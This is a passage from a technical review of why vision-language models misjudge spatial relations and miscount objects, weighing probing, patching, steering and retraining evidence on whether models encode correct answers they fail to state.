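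A model can also answer incorrectly after writing a true sentence. After writing "F is in front of K", it may answer "no" to "Is K behind F?" When the written statement was true, the error rate was 29.5% for questions that reversed the relation in this way and 2.4% for questions that repeated it. Here, as in the confusion of target and reference that Song and colleagues studied, the model fails to use a correct relation when answering the question.

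A correct immediate answer can be a lucky guess, especially when there are only two options. Reasoning also corrected 2,502 of the seven models' wrong answers on the same tests, so many of the 3,014 losses may reflect answers that could easily have been right or wrong.

Qwen3-VL-32B provides stronger evidence. On 1,600 questions balanced for size and height, it got 96.3% right when answering immediately, leaving about 59 errors. If those errors were all wrong guesses, about as many of its correct answers should have been lucky guesses. But reasoning turned 150 correct answers into wrong ones, too many for lucky guesses to easily explain.

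Zhang also found that the models' activations still encoded the true depth order even when the relation they wrote was false. At the word stating the relation, a probe recovered the true order with 88% to 93% balanced accuracy in three models, and 82% in Qwen3-VL-32B. Zhang fitted the probes among cases where the models had written the same claim, so the claim alone could not explain their accuracy. Steering along the probe direction gave no net gain in accuracy, so it did not show a way to make the models use this information.

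Some closed models behaved differently. Zhang gave each model the text it had written earlier, with the conclusion removed, then swapped which of two overlapping shapes was in front.

| Model | Immediate answer | Own text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 |
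| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 |

*Image effect in percentage points on difficult scenes of overlapping shapes, from Zhang.*

The first three models followed the new image even though it contradicted their text. Claude and GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned again before answering, while Zhang had turned reasoning off for the other three models. The contrast may therefore come from the settings as much as from the models. Noticing a changed image is also easier than correcting a mistake about the original one. Claude's written relation was already false in 17 cases, and the reported effect of −52.9 points implies that Claude still answered at least nine of these wrongly when it saw the original image again.

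Reasoning can also help. Many open models tend to answer that the lower object in an image is closer, and writing out their reasoning reduced this bias in all 13 models that Zhang tested for it. InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 points on the balanced questions. In general, reasoning helped when the relation a model wrote out was more accurate than the answer it gave without reasoning.

### An extra answer option

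The answer options alone can also change a model's choice. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, describe a model that correctly answers whether one object is left or right of another. When "behind" becomes a third option, the model chooses it whichever of the six orders the options appear in.

The researchers tested nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on simple rendered scenes. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly with the options in every order. They then selected 55 combinations of model, image set, true relation and answer options in which the model was perfect with two options but its accuracy fell by at least 80 percentage points when a third spatial word was added. The average fall was 97.8 points, compared with 16.7 when the third option was an unrelated word such as "violin". The added spatial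 word made up 97.7% of the wrong answers.

If the options come after the image and the question, the vectors up to the first changed option are identical in both runs. The extra option must therefore change the answer after that point, and can't have damaged the encoder's layout or the locations at the object words.

Those earlier vectors could still be inaccurate. A model that wrongly places an object behind another instead of to its left may still choose "left" when the only alternative is "right". The two-option question therefore tests whether the model can tell left from right, but not whether it can tell left from behind. A better check would offer only the true relation and the added one, in this case "left" and "behind".

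A probe that had to distinguish all four relations from the activation at the last token identified the true one in 99.8% of the failed answers, on average across seven models. With blank images, this fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected by chance. The correct relation was therefore readable from the activation even when the model answered wrongly, but this does not show that the model's own later layers could read it equally well.

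Ma and colleagues used patching to narrow down where in the network the answer changes. They replaced the last token's whole vector in a failed three-option run with the one from a correct two-option run. From about 60% of the way through the network, this restored the correct answer in every case. From about 64%, the reverse swap made correct answers wrong. At those depths, the last token may already contain the chosen answer, so the swaps show where the choice is in place but not what caused it.

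The researchers also compared activations at an added spatial word with those at an unrelated word, then zeroed the entries that differed most. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 of the 896 entries in the residual stream at layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to above 80%. Removing 200 of the 4,864 neurons in one layer's feed-forward network had a similar effect. Random sets of the same size worked less well.

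Neuron knockout was less effective in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the best accuracy was 32%. Zeroing enough of the activation at "behind" may work simply by stopping the model from reading that word as a spatial option, which brings the task closer to the two-option question the model could already answer. The experiment supports the claim that the meaning of "behind" biases the model toward that answer, but it doesn't show why this bias outweighs the correct relation.

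Training fixed the problem more generally. Ma and colleagues trained only small additions to the language model, using scenes with one pair of objects, and left the encoder and projector unchanged. Accuracy on the selected three-option cases rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, while two-option accuracy stayed almost perfect. They balanced how often each word was correct or incorrect in the training data, so the model could not improve just by avoiding "behind".

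The training also helped on other images. With four options, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's score on What'sUp photographs rose from 16.2% to 84.2%. The scoring rule magnifies such gains, because a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options. A model that had an independent 97% chance of being correct on each order would get credit for only 48% of questions. Even so, the unchanged encoder evidently supplied enough information for much better answers. The language model may have learned to resist the added word, to read the relation more accurately, or both.

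### Attention in the wrong place

Another possibility is that the model encodes the location in the visual tokens but attends to the wrong part of the image. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that VLMs rely too much on text, and that increasing attention to the image isn't enough because the attention also has to fall on the relevant places. They found different attention patterns for familiar relations, such as "on the left side of", and less familiar ones, such as "in front of".

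The AdaptVis method sharpens attention when the model is confident and spreads it more widely when it is not. One way to do this is to multiply the attention scores by a constant. Two patches with scores of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the attention. Doubling the scores changes this to 88% and 12%, while halving them gives 62% and 38%. Sharpening helps if attention is already on the right part of the image, and a wider spread can help the model find that part if it isn't.

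Chen and colleagues report that AdaptVis raises scores by up to 50 points on spatial tests that include What'sUp, without further training. It avoids a major weakness of many steering repairs because it relies on the model's confidence rather than the correct answer. But 50 points is the best case, and higher accuracy does not show whether the object's name already encoded the right location, since better attention might have supplied it.

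Misdirected attention does not seem to explain all the errors caused by extra answer options. Ma and colleagues measured the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention that fell on the region containing both objects in two cases. In the first, it was 26% for correct answers and 28% for wrong ones. In the second, it was 51% and 56%. Two cases are too few to rule out attention problems in other cases, and attention to the right region doesn't guarantee that the model extracts the right relation.

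*Attention in Space* (2026) reports that only a few attention heads specialise in spatial tasks. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it. These results show that the heads matter and that the models have some unused ability, but they don't show that the models had encoded the correct location when they failed.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) proposes that the visual tokens' vectors are so large that they drown out information about position when the model computes attention. Reducing the vectors' magnitude improved spatial performance, and may have done so by making the position signal easier to use. This explanation differs from one in which the model encodes the correct location but ignores it at the end.

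Researchers have also improved a VLM's spatial answers by adding steering vectors to its activations that were extracted from the language model it was built on. The vectors represented spatial relations and came from general sentences about space, so they did not contain the answer for any particular image. The improvement suggests that the two models share some spatial concepts, but it could equally come from more attention to spatial information or from better use of a location already encoded.

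None of the studies of these attention and steering repairs measured what location the model had encoded in the failures that were corrected. The failures reported by Zhang and by Ma and colleagues would allow a better test, because probes can often read the correct relation in those cases. Researchers could apply AdaptVis to those cases and to failures where the probe reads the wrong relation. If AdaptVis mainly corrected the first group, it would be helping the model use what it had already encoded, whereas if it mainly corrected the second, it would be supplying better information about the image.

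## Why counts go wrong

When a model miscounts, as when it confuses left and right, it may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer and fail to give it. To count seven dots, a model has to find each dot, keep it distinct from its neighbours, avoid counting it twice and turn the total into a word. If it answers "six", it may have missed a dot, merged two that lie close together, or encoded all seven and still produced the wrong number. A correct answer doesn't prove that every step worked, because errors can cancel out, as when a model skips one dot and counts another twice.

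Models differ widely in how far they can count. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) estimated how many black dots each of nine models could count before its accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 6 and 7 for two Qwen3-VL models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are rough (Claude's 95% interval runs from 6 to 50), but the gap between the weakest and strongest models is clear. Most experiments on how models count internally use open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and at most nine or ten objects.

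### How a count reaches the answer

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, used patching to trace how a count passes through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots, for example three and five, but not in layout. Copying the visual tokens' activations from the run on the second image into the run on the first made the model give the second image's number, but only before about layer 15. In later layers, copying the activations of the prompt's last token changed the answer instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Patching attention heads one at a time had a noticeable effect for 43 of the 784 heads. These results show the route a count takes through the model, but not where counting errors arise.

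In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) looked at what the visual tokens contain before that handover. They copied activations from one part of an image into a placeholder in a simple counting question, then recorded the number the model gave. In images of five identical shapes, activations from the region around the first shape usually produced "one" and those from the region around the fifth usually produced "five", as if the model kept a running count of the shapes. The fourth shape produced "five" more often than "four", possibly because the vision encoder lets every patch take in information from all the others. The running count was much clearer in lists of repeated words, where a token can use only what came before it.

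If the model keeps a running count, the count should continue from whatever value it receives. Suppose one image has five squares and another has four. Copying the last square of the first image into the place of the first square in the second should make the model answer 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Hasani and colleagues scored such swaps by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer (here, 8) and the fall in the probability of the original answer (4), so a perfect result would be close to 1. The VLM scored between 0.22 and 0.51, depending on the prompt and on how many objects they copied. A running count therefore explains part of the model's behaviour, but other tokens also contribute. Background patches often carried at least as much information about the total as the objects did.

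### Probes for the true count and the stated count

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) argue that models often encode the correct number but state a different one. They tested two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on images of one to nine shapes on a white background. They trained three probes on the activation at the last text token. One predicted the true count, another predicted the count the model would state, and the third predicted whether the answer would be wrong.

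The probes for the true count all scored above 80% on F1, except for a simple probe that fitted the count as a single number along one direction. F1 is close to accuracy when all nine counts are equally common. The probes that scored above 80% also reached their best scores in earlier layers than the probes for the stated count, which suggests that the true count is available before the model has computed its answer.

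We can learn a lot about failed items from the probe scores for InternVL2-1B, because the model answered only about 26% of the images correctly. Out of every 100 images, a probe with 80% accuracy must be right on at least 54 of the 74 that the model got wrong, even if it is also right on all 26 that the model got right.

But the probe may be detecting coloured area rather than a count. The shapes had a fixed size, so an image with more of them also had more coloured area. A probe could estimate the number from that area even if the model had not yet done most of the work of counting. Che and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier probing work. They say that on simple synthetic images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the language model has processed the input.

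### Misalignment in two dimensions

El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions that the first two probes use. In a simplified example, an activation has only two entries. The image contains seven shapes, the model is about to answer "five", and the activation is (7, 5). The probe for the true count reads the first entry, along the direction (1, 0), and the probe for the stated count reads the second, along (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If later layers use only the second entry, the true count doesn't affect the answer. If the model's answers always matched the count it had encoded, both probes could use the same direction, with a cosine of 1.

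Real probes use several directions each, so the researchers paired the main directions of both probes as closely as possible and averaged the cosines of the pairs. The average was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, though still limited, for the linear ones. They conclude that the correct count is only weakly connected to the part of the activation that determines the answer.

Perpendicular probes can still read the same information. Suppose the model always stores the same count twice, so that the activation is (7, 7) for seven shapes and (5, 5) for five. A probe that reads only the first entry and a probe that reads only the second are both perfect, and they are perpendicular. Activations with thousands of entries often contain this kind of redundancy, and two neural-network probes that start from different random weights may learn very different directions for the same target.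 A useful baseline would be to train two probes for the true count from different starting points. If they were almost as misaligned as the probes for the true and stated counts, the low average would do little to explain why the model errs.

### Steering towards the correct number

To test whether the probe's directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B at the last token of the prompt. The probe for the true count has one weight vector w for each number, and they used the difference between two of them:

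h′ = h + α · RMS(h) · (w(true) − w(stated)) / |w(true) − w(stated)|

RMS(h) is the length of the activation divided by the square root of its number of entries. This model has 896 entries, so α = 30 adds a vector about as long as the activation itself. The researchers tried strengths from 5 to 65.

On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% at the best steering strengths. It rose by 6 to 8 points on two of the other three image sets. Steering in random directions barely changed accuracy when it was weak and lowered accuracy when it was strong.

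The formula for the edit includes the correct answer, so the edit could work equally well in a model that didn't represent the number of shapes. The experiment shows that the probe's directions influence the stated number, but not that the model represented the correct number before the edit.

Random directions are also an unequal control. When the model's first answer is already correct, the formula subtracts a vector from itself and changes nothing, whereas a random vector can still make the answer wrong. Taken literally, the formula could never lower accuracy, yet the paper reports a drop below the baseline at high strengths on one image set, so the researchers must have handled some images differently. A fairer control would use the same method to steer the model towards a wrong number. If that worked as often as steering towards the right number, the steering would be a general way of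 changing the answer. A stronger test of the paper's own claim would steer towards the number the probe predicts from the activation, without using the label.

The rise from 27% to 46% corrects, on balance, only about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the researchers supplied the right answer each time. Evidently, either the later layers don't rely much on these directions at this layer and token, or other information outweighs them.

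### A detector that asks for a second attempt

Once trained, the third probe can predict errors without the correct answers. When it predicted an error, El-Shangiti and colleagues showed the model its first answer, told it the answer was "definitely wrong", and asked again. Averaged over the detectors they tried, the largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on mixed colours and shapes, and the average gain on the synthetic images was 5.3 points. They compared this with asking again about every image and about an equal number of randomly chosen images.

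| Model | First answer | All images again | Random images again | Flagged images again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +7.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3 | +7.5 | +5.4 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 | +4.8 | +1.6 | +4.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent and change in percentage points, averaged over the four synthetic image sets from the figures of El-Shangiti and colleagues.*

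When asked again about every image, InternVL2-1B loses about as many correct answers as it gains. It is the only model for which using the detector to choose which images to ask about again works clearly better. For the other three models, the detector mainly saves computation. On CountBench, a set of photographs, asking again about every image gained slightly more on average than using the detector (6.9 points compared with 6.4).

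These gains are also weak evidence about whether the model had encoded the correct count. Telling it that "five" is wrong leaves eight possible answers, so a random choice would be right 12.5% of the time. When the detector correctly flagged an error, InternVL2-1B's second answer was right in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the images and the detector. Qwen3-VL-8B's was right in 25% to 61%, but its errors are probably small. When Che and colleagues tested the same model on dots, it was exactly right 73% of the time and within one of the true number 95% of the time. A model that is off by one and then picks at random between the two neighbouring numbers would be right about half the time.

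The detector may work by identifying hard images. Models err more often on images with many objects, so a detector that can only tell crowded images from sparse ones can still predict errors fairly well. El-Shangiti and colleagues give this explanation for detectors they trained on the vision encoder's activations. It could also partly explain why detection works at the last text token, although a detector there can also use signs of the coming answer.

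### Retraining only the output layer

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, place the fault at the end of the model. They tested five generative VLMs on counting one to nine coloured shapes and trained linear probes on each layer. At the last layer, the probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the final token, but LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. The other models showed a similar gap. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final vector into logits.

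Retraining raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 78.1% on synthetic images. This is better evidence for misreporting than the steering result, because the retrained layer never receives the correct answer for the test image and can only use what the frozen layers have put into the final vector. The gain was much smaller on photographs, where separate retraining raised accuracy from 57.8% to 62.2%.

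The 78.1% is also lower than it should be if the final vector contained an exact count in a general form. An output layer is a linear readout, so a near-perfect linear probe implies that some output layer could count those images almost perfectly. But the probes were trained and tested on the same kinds of shapes, while the retrained output layer learned from white shapes and coloured plus signs and then had to count coloured circles, squares, triangles and stars. Weights that recover the count for one kind of shape apparently transfer only partly to another, as expected if they rely on coloured area or another feature that grows with the count. Imperfect training could also explain some of the shortfall.

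In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoided the area problem by using Go boards with black stones to count and varying numbers of white stones to ignore. They trained a tiny VLM to count characters in text up to 99, but stones in images only up to 49. Beyond 49 stones, its answers were always wrong. A probe that checked each patch for a black stone still found the right total on boards with up to 120. When they masked one to five of the detected stones on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly that number, so the model was using the same stones that the probe found.

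The model could also judge whether a board and a list of characters had the same number of items. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model registers quantities it cannot output as numbers.

Part of this follows from the design. Each stone filled exactly one patch, so the stones were easy to tell apart, and the probe found each stone separately while the researchers added them up. The model had also never seen an image paired with a number above 49. Pang and colleagues report the same main bottleneck in Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards, with some added noise in the earlier steps. The early steps should matter more in ordinary photographs, where objects differ in size, overlap and span several patches.

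### Letting the model mark the objects

When a model answers with a single number, nobody can see which objects it counted. Jia and colleagues therefore let models place numbered tags on the image, look at the result and add more before answering. The researchers compared every tag with the objects' true positions.

| Model | Dots, up to 60 | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Pointing error |
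|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 → 94 | 89 → 87 | 52 → 45 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 → 50 | 71 → 71 | 23 → 22 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48 → 36 | 66 → 79 | 25 → 32 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 → 62 | 74 → 82 | 24 → 21 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 → 18 | 67 → 66 | 12 → 12 | 40.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent, direct answer → with tags, from Jia and colleagues. The last column gives the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.*

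Tagging mostly did not improve accuracy. Of the nine models, only Flash-Lite on dots and Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs with few objects showed statistically clear gains. Several models that pointed imprecisely did much worse on dots. Listing coordinates without seeing them drawn on the image worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons. However, the direct answers are a hard baseline to beat, because many of the closed models still used hidden reasoning before answering.

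In the models that point precisely, the tags seem to determine the answer. When the researchers secretly removed one correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of cases, and its final answer matched the number of visible tags equally often. The tags are therefore a reasonable record of how it counts in this setting, though they may not show how it counts when it answers directly.

On crowded photographs, Flash-Lite left 38 of every 100 objects untagged and tagged only about 4 twice. It skipped objects far more often than it repeated them, but 38 overstates the skipping because a tag that lands too far from its object counts both as a missed object and as a tag on nothing. Flash-Lite placed 25 tags on nothing per 100 objects. Even if every one of them was meant for an untagged object, it would still have skipped about 13 in 100. The scoring can't show how many objects GPT-5 mini skipped.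 That model was scored as leaving 79 of every 100 objects in dots and crowded photographs untagged, mainly because it points so badly.

Flash-Lite also had trouble tracking where it was in a count. When Jia and colleagues told it to tag the same dots twice, its two totals disagreed 22 percentage points more often if the second pass reversed the order than if it repeated the order. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed almost no such effect.

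### Known but misreported, or never kept apart

Most current models make few errors when counting up to four objects. Che and colleagues plotted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations on a two-dimensional map and found separate clusters for one to four dots, but increasingly overlapping clusters for larger numbers. They attribute the model's errors on larger numbers to this overlap. However, a two-dimensional map can hide differences that exist in thousands of dimensions, and the near-perfect probes of Alghisi and colleagues suggest that some of these differences remain.

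For five to nine objects, the evidence that models misreport the count is strongest when the image contains only the objects to be counted. Retraining the output layer helped all five models that Alghisi and colleagues tested. The same study suggests that selecting the right objects is a separate problem. When the models had to count large magenta circles, adding small red stars lowered accuracy by 14 points on average, and adding large red circles lowered it by 23. The exception was InternVL3, which did better with the stars and only slightly worse with the red circles. The researchers probed only images without these distractors, so nobody knows whether the correct count was still readable in the harder scenes.

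Hasani and colleagues also found that the count signal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens weakened beyond five objects, although it stayed strong up to ten in text. This suggests that the fault arises earlier in this model. The model's attention to the objects may be part of the problem. When Che and colleagues trained the same model on synthetic images, accuracy on realistic generated pictures rose from 73.5% to 79.8%, and to 82.3% when they also rewarded the model for attending to the objects. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) redirected attention towards the objects while the model ran. El-Shangiti and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

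In newer results, identical objects often aren't the hardest to count. They should be if models fail to keep objects apart because the objects share features, as Campbell and colleagues proposed. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 90.6% of images when all the shapes were identical, and in 79.3% when both colours and shapes varied. It did worst, at 67.0%, when the shapes varied but had the same colour. This model may have trouble treating different shapes as members of one set to be counted.

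Above ten objects, the evidence suggests more strongly that models lose track of objects, at least in natural images and when the model must answer at once. When Hasani and colleagues drew lines dividing images of 10 to 20 objects into four regions, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4% without any written reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning on the undivided images, accuracy was only 15.3%. It isn't obvious why lines on the image would help if the fault were only in the output layer. However, the lines may also have encouraged the model to assume equal numbers in each region, as in the earlier experiment with four rows. Hasani and colleagues also found that larger counts become readable only in later layers, so a model may run out of layers before it finishes counting. Pang and colleagues' tiny model is the clearest example of a fault in naming the count, because it still represented each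 stone separately at counts far beyond those it could name.

Deleting objects from images that a model miscounts could distinguish between the two readings. Suppose an image contains seven shapes and the model answers "six". Researchers could remove each shape in turn, always starting from the full image. If removing one particular shape leaves the answer at six, while removing any of the others lowers it to five, the model had probably missed that shape. If the answer is five whichever shape they remove, the model is responding to all seven and reporting one too few. Pang and colleagues masked stones this way, but only within the range where their model counted perfectly.
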